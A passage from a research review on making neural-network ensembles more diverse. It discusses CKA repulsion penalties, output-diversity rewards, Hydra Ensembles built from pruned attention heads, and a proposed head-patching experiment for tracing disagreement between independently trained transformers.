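where $K_l^m$ is the table of network $m$ at layer $l$, for $M$ networks with $L$ layers. With $s=2$, the push at an angle of 10 degrees is 216 times as strong as at 60 degrees. With plain CKA it would be only a fifth as strong.

They judged the ensembles mainly by how well the ensembles' uncertainty distinguished unfamiliar images, such as photographs of house numbers, from familiar ones. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

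| Five ResNet-18 networks | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC | TinyImageNet accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 96.3% | 96.2% | 63.0% | 89.8% |
| With repulsion | 96.2% | 96.7% | 63.1% | 92.7% |
| With repulsion and artificial outliers | 96.2% | 99.9% | 61.9% | 99.3% |

Repulsion barely changed accuracy and slightly improved the detection of house numbers. The large gains in the last row are hard to attribute to repulsion, because that version also trains the networks to be uncertain about artificial outliers such as noise and distorted pictures.

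Better detection does not always mean more disagreement, either. In a test with ten smaller networks, Smerkous and colleagues combined repulsion with a different training method. Compared with a plain ensemble from an earlier paper, AUROC was higher when based on the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction (89.2 per cent, against 84.3), but lower when based only on disagreement between members (71.0 per cent, against 73.6).

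Penalties on the inner workings of ensembles were used earlier in security. *PARL* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2021) penalised members whose layers respond similarly to changes in the input, so that an image crafted to fool one member would be less likely to fool the rest.

### The same penalty in a language model

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tried a CKA penalty on both image networks and transformers. The members train one after another. For each batch, member $i$ draws a random earlier member $j$ and adds

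$$\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\mathrm{CKA}(X_l^i,X_l^j)$$

to its ordinary loss, where $N$ is the number of chosen layers and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The image networks were ResNet-18s trained on small ImageNet images. Yunis trained a linear classifier on the ensemble's features to classify CIFAR-100 images. It reached 29.8 per cent accuracy when the networks differed only in their random seed and 35.7 per cent when they were trained with the penalty, so the penalised networks had picked up information that the others missed. This test measures what the features contain, not how often the ensemble's members disagree.

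The gain disappeared with language models. Yunis trained ensembles of six small transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The loss was 7.68 when the members differed only in random seed and 7.69 with the penalty, and four variants of the penalty did no better. The penalty had lowered CKA between the members' layers as intended, but the gradients of the prediction loss at those layers were as similar as before. Yunis concludes that training reduced the penalty without changing what the transformers predict.

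The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because similar gradients don't guarantee similar predictions. The models also predicted Wikipedia very poorly, with a loss of 7.68 (a perplexity of about 2,200), so the test could have missed a real benefit.

Penalties on weights are even easier to satisfy without making the representations differ. Yunis also barred new image networks from using the strongest directions in the weights of earlier ones. By CKA, the new networks were about as similar as networks that differed only in their random seed, perhaps because they had learned the same features in a different order. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports a similar failure with 32 small classifiers on top of one frozen network. Forcing the classifiers' weights to be perpendicular left the average of $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ at 0.015, the same as with no penalty, whereas a penalty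 on what the classifiers compute raised it to 0.52.

### Forcing the predictions to differ

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, intervened on the models' predictions rather than their internals. They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, adding to the loss one of four terms that could reward or penalize differences between the members' outputs. As with squared error, the ensemble's loss is its members' average loss minus a measure of their diversity, so rewarding diversity helps only if it increases diversity by more than it increases the average loss.

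Rewarding diversity during training improved 73 per cent of 86 ensembles of small networks. With large networks, it made 61 per cent of 134 ensembles worse and made no significant difference to another 29 per cent. The accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet fell from 71.5 to 70.2 per cent under the strongest reward. When diversity was penalised instead, 74 per cent of 149 ensembles of large networks did as well as before or better.

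Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a network is already confident and right. Suppose two members both give the correct answer a probability of 0.99. They can differ substantially only if at least one gets worse, for example if its probability falls to 0.70. Diversity then rises from 0 to 0.015, but the members' average loss rises from 0.010 to 0.183, and the ensemble's loss rises from 0.010 to 0.168. Training can't apply the reward only to future mistakes, so the reward also worsens correct answers. It can worsen more of them in large classifiers, which are confident and right more often than small ones.

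This doesn't contradict the gains in *Exploring new ways*, and Abe and colleagues say explicitly that they did not study methods that act on features. A hidden layer can change a great deal without changing a confident correct answer, which is probably why the penalised ResNet34s lost so little accuracy. It would also explain why their errors diverged so little. Rewarding differences in the outputs does change the members' behaviour, but it makes the individual members worse. In both cases there is little room for improvement when the members are already right most of the time, and the best penalised pair gained only 0.3 percentage points over an ordinary one.

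Yunis also tested language models, where encouraging diversity might do less harm because the models are often unsure about the next token and make fewer confident predictions that it could disrupt. The tests rewarded differences in the output probabilities and gave more weight to tokens that earlier members predicted poorly. The losses ranged from 7.65 to 7.69, compared with 7.68 for ensembles whose members differed only in random seed. These differences are within the variation between runs, so the methods had no clear effect.

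### Three models from one by removing heads

None of these interventions targeted attention heads. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. Its method, Hydra Ensembles, makes three copies of one trained transformer, removes different heads from each, and combines the copies into a single network. The main tests use ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

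They choose the heads to remove in one of two ways:

- Taylor pruning estimates from the gradients how much the loss would rise without each head, and removes the heads that seem to matter least. It needs no special data.
- Circuit pruning needs a validation set with noisy or unfamiliar inputs. An existing method called Headmap finds the heads that matter most for a chosen goal, such as accuracy, detecting outliers or both, and the rest go.

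The goal used to choose heads affects both accuracy and outlier detection. With eight heads per layer and no further training, heads chosen for accuracy gave 73.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and an outlier AUROC of 80.8. Heads chosen for outlier detection gave 71.1 per cent accuracy and an AUROC of 81.9. For image and text classification, each pruned copy is then fine-tuned separately, which recovers most of the lost accuracy.

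The fused attention layer runs the three copies side by side. It keeps a separate residual stream $X^{(m)}$ for each copy and multiplies all three by a matrix made of separate blocks:

$$\begin{pmatrix}X^{(1)}&X^{(2)}&X^{(3)}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}W^{(1)}&0&0\\0&W^{(2)}&0\\0&0&W^{(3)}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}X^{(1)}W^{(1)}&X^{(2)}W^{(2)}&X^{(3)}W^{(3)}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros stop the copies from mixing. With eight heads left in each copy, the layer has 24 heads, and each reads from and writes to its own copy's stream. But the method averages the weights of the feed-forward layers (MLP blocks) over the three copies and applies the averaged layer to every stream. Averaging is reasonable because the copies started from the same weights, so their hidden units are still in the same order.

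The fused network has 116 million parameters, compared with 87 million for the original and 260 million for three full networks. It takes 7 per cent longer to run than the original in 16-bit arithmetic, but 2.7 times as long in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Hydra against deep ensembles

The deep ensemble in this table is three ViT-B/16 networks that Gabetni and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned separately. NLL is the average negative log of the probability the model gives to the right answer, so lower is better. AUROC is averaged over several sets of unfamiliar images.

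| Model | ImageNet accuracy | NLL | AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.7% | 0.71 | 84.4 | 92.2% | 0.25 | 85.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.2% | 0.65 | 85.5 | 93.5% | 0.22 | 86.1 |
| One network, circuit pruning | 80.2% | 0.77 | 85.7 | 91.7% | 0.30 | 89.8 |
| Hydra, Taylor pruning | 81.2% | 0.75 | 85.4 | 92.0% | 0.28 | 88.9 |
| Hydra, circuit pruning | 80.9% | 0.74 | 86.3 | 92.1% | 0.28 | 89.4 |

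Hydra is less accurate than the deep ensemble on both datasets, and its NLL is worse than even the original network's. Its calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) is about 0.01 or less, like the deep ensemble's. Hydra's advantage is in detecting unfamiliar images.

Most of that advantage seems to come from keeping the right heads rather than from combining three members with different sets of heads. On ImageNet, a single network with circuit pruning achieves about 70 per cent of Hydra's AUROC gain over the original network, and on CIFAR-100 it does slightly better than Hydra. Results for BERT on film reviews are similar, with an AUROC of 70.2 for the original network, 75.0 for one pruned network and 77.6 for Hydra.

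### Do the heads carry the diversity?

Gabetni and colleagues argue that Hydra's diversity comes from its attention heads. In one test, they compare the usual version, which averages the feed-forward layers, with a version in which each member keeps its own. AUROC on ImageNet was 86.29 with averaging and 86.26 without. Accuracy was 80.88 per cent with averaging and 81.00 per cent without, and NLL and calibration error did not change. They reason that calibration and outlier detection should have suffered if averaging had made the members more alike.

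The test supports only the narrower claim that differences between these particular feed-forward layers hardly matter. The layers began as exact copies and could diverge only during a round of fine-tuning, so there was little difference for averaging to remove. In independently trained models, the feed-forward layers have no common starting point and could account for much of the disagreement. Stable calibration is also indirect evidence, since two ensembles can be equally well calibrated but disagree by different amounts, and the comparison doesn't include the disagreement rate.

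Another experiment does measure disagreement. It uses a single ranking of the heads and, for each member separately, removes 48 heads drawn at random from 100 candidates. On average, two members share about 23 of their removed heads, and about 50 of the network's 144 heads are removed from one member but not the other. Gabetni and colleagues varied the choice of heads, the order of the data and the randomness in computing gradients, alone and in combination.

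| What differs between members | Disagreement on ordinary images | Disagreement on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Removed heads | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Data order | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Gradient randomness | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| All of these | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Deep ensemble, for comparison | 0.13 | 0.58 |

This is much better evidence. Removing different heads from copies of one network makes them disagree nearly as often as separately trained networks do. The disagreement also raised the ensemble's accuracy, from 80.1 per cent with identical members to 80.8 per cent.

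But deleting a third of the heads severely damages a network, and three copies missing different heads will make different mistakes even if no head has a special role. Averaging their outputs would cancel some of those mistakes and raise accuracy. The ensemble's calibration error was 0.12, compared with 0.01 for the original network, so the damage was considerable. A good control would remove enough feed-forward units, instead of heads, to lower accuracy by the same amount. If the resulting copies disagreed just as much, there would be no reason to attribute the disagreement to attention heads in particular.

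The Hydra experiment also can't show what happens when two runs learn different heads, because all the heads in a Hydra ensemble share a backbone and come from one training run. Variation added late to a single run usually produces little disagreement. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* finds that members' predictions differ less the longer the members train together before separating, following a power law. Zamyatin and colleagues found almost no disagreement between members that share most of their weights. Hydra avoids this by deleting parts of the network, which is quite different from training with a new seed.

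### What tracing disagreement to a head would take

No published study appears to have swapped, removed or patched mismatched heads between independently trained transformers and measured how the models' disagreement changes. Bali and colleagues switched off unstable heads, but they did so within one model and measured perplexity. The studies that penalize CKA apply the penalty to whole layers, and most of the networks they use have no attention heads.

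The closest existing method may be the one in *Weight Patching* (2026). It runs a base model and a specialised version of that model on the same input, and copies activations from the specialised model into the base model. Two seeds would first need their residual streams aligned with a rotation, and their heads matched. One could then replace the output of head $h$ in model A with the output of its counterpart $h'$ in model B, and compute

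$$\Delta_h=\mathrm{Dis}(A,B)-\mathrm{Dis}(A_{h\leftarrow h'},B),$$

where Dis is the disagreement rate and $A_{h\leftarrow h'}$ is model A with the replacement. A positive value means that the replacement brings A's answers closer to B's.

Even then, the head itself might not be responsible, because copying its output also copies differences that arose in B's earlier layers. To check, one would have to repeat the test by transplanting the head's weights, suitably rotated, so that the head reads A's own residual stream. If copying the output reduces disagreement but transplanting the weights doesn't, the difference probably arose in earlier layers.

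A fall in disagreement would also need checking. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which examines what patching can establish about a head's role within one model, warns that a patch may shift the probabilities of answers without changing their ranking. Such a shift shows only that the patch affects the model. For two seeds, the informative inputs are those on which they disagree, where the patched model should switch to B's answer rather than just any other.

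Random replacements are a necessary control, and one set is not enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that switching off one random set of heads in Pythia-1B gave a result of 36 per cent, while eight further random sets averaged 8 per cent. It recommends at least five random sets whenever the effect is large or unexpected. Swapping heads that already match almost perfectly would be another useful control, because any change in the answers would then come mostly from alignment errors.

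Replacing heads one at a time could still miss the cause, because when several heads do the same job, as in the induction networks of Singh and colleagues, the others may compensate for the one replaced. The experiment would also have to replace groups of heads, and compare the effects with those of replacing feed-forward layers at the same depth. Replacing the entire residual stream at that depth would give a rough upper limit on how much disagreement any of these parts could explain.
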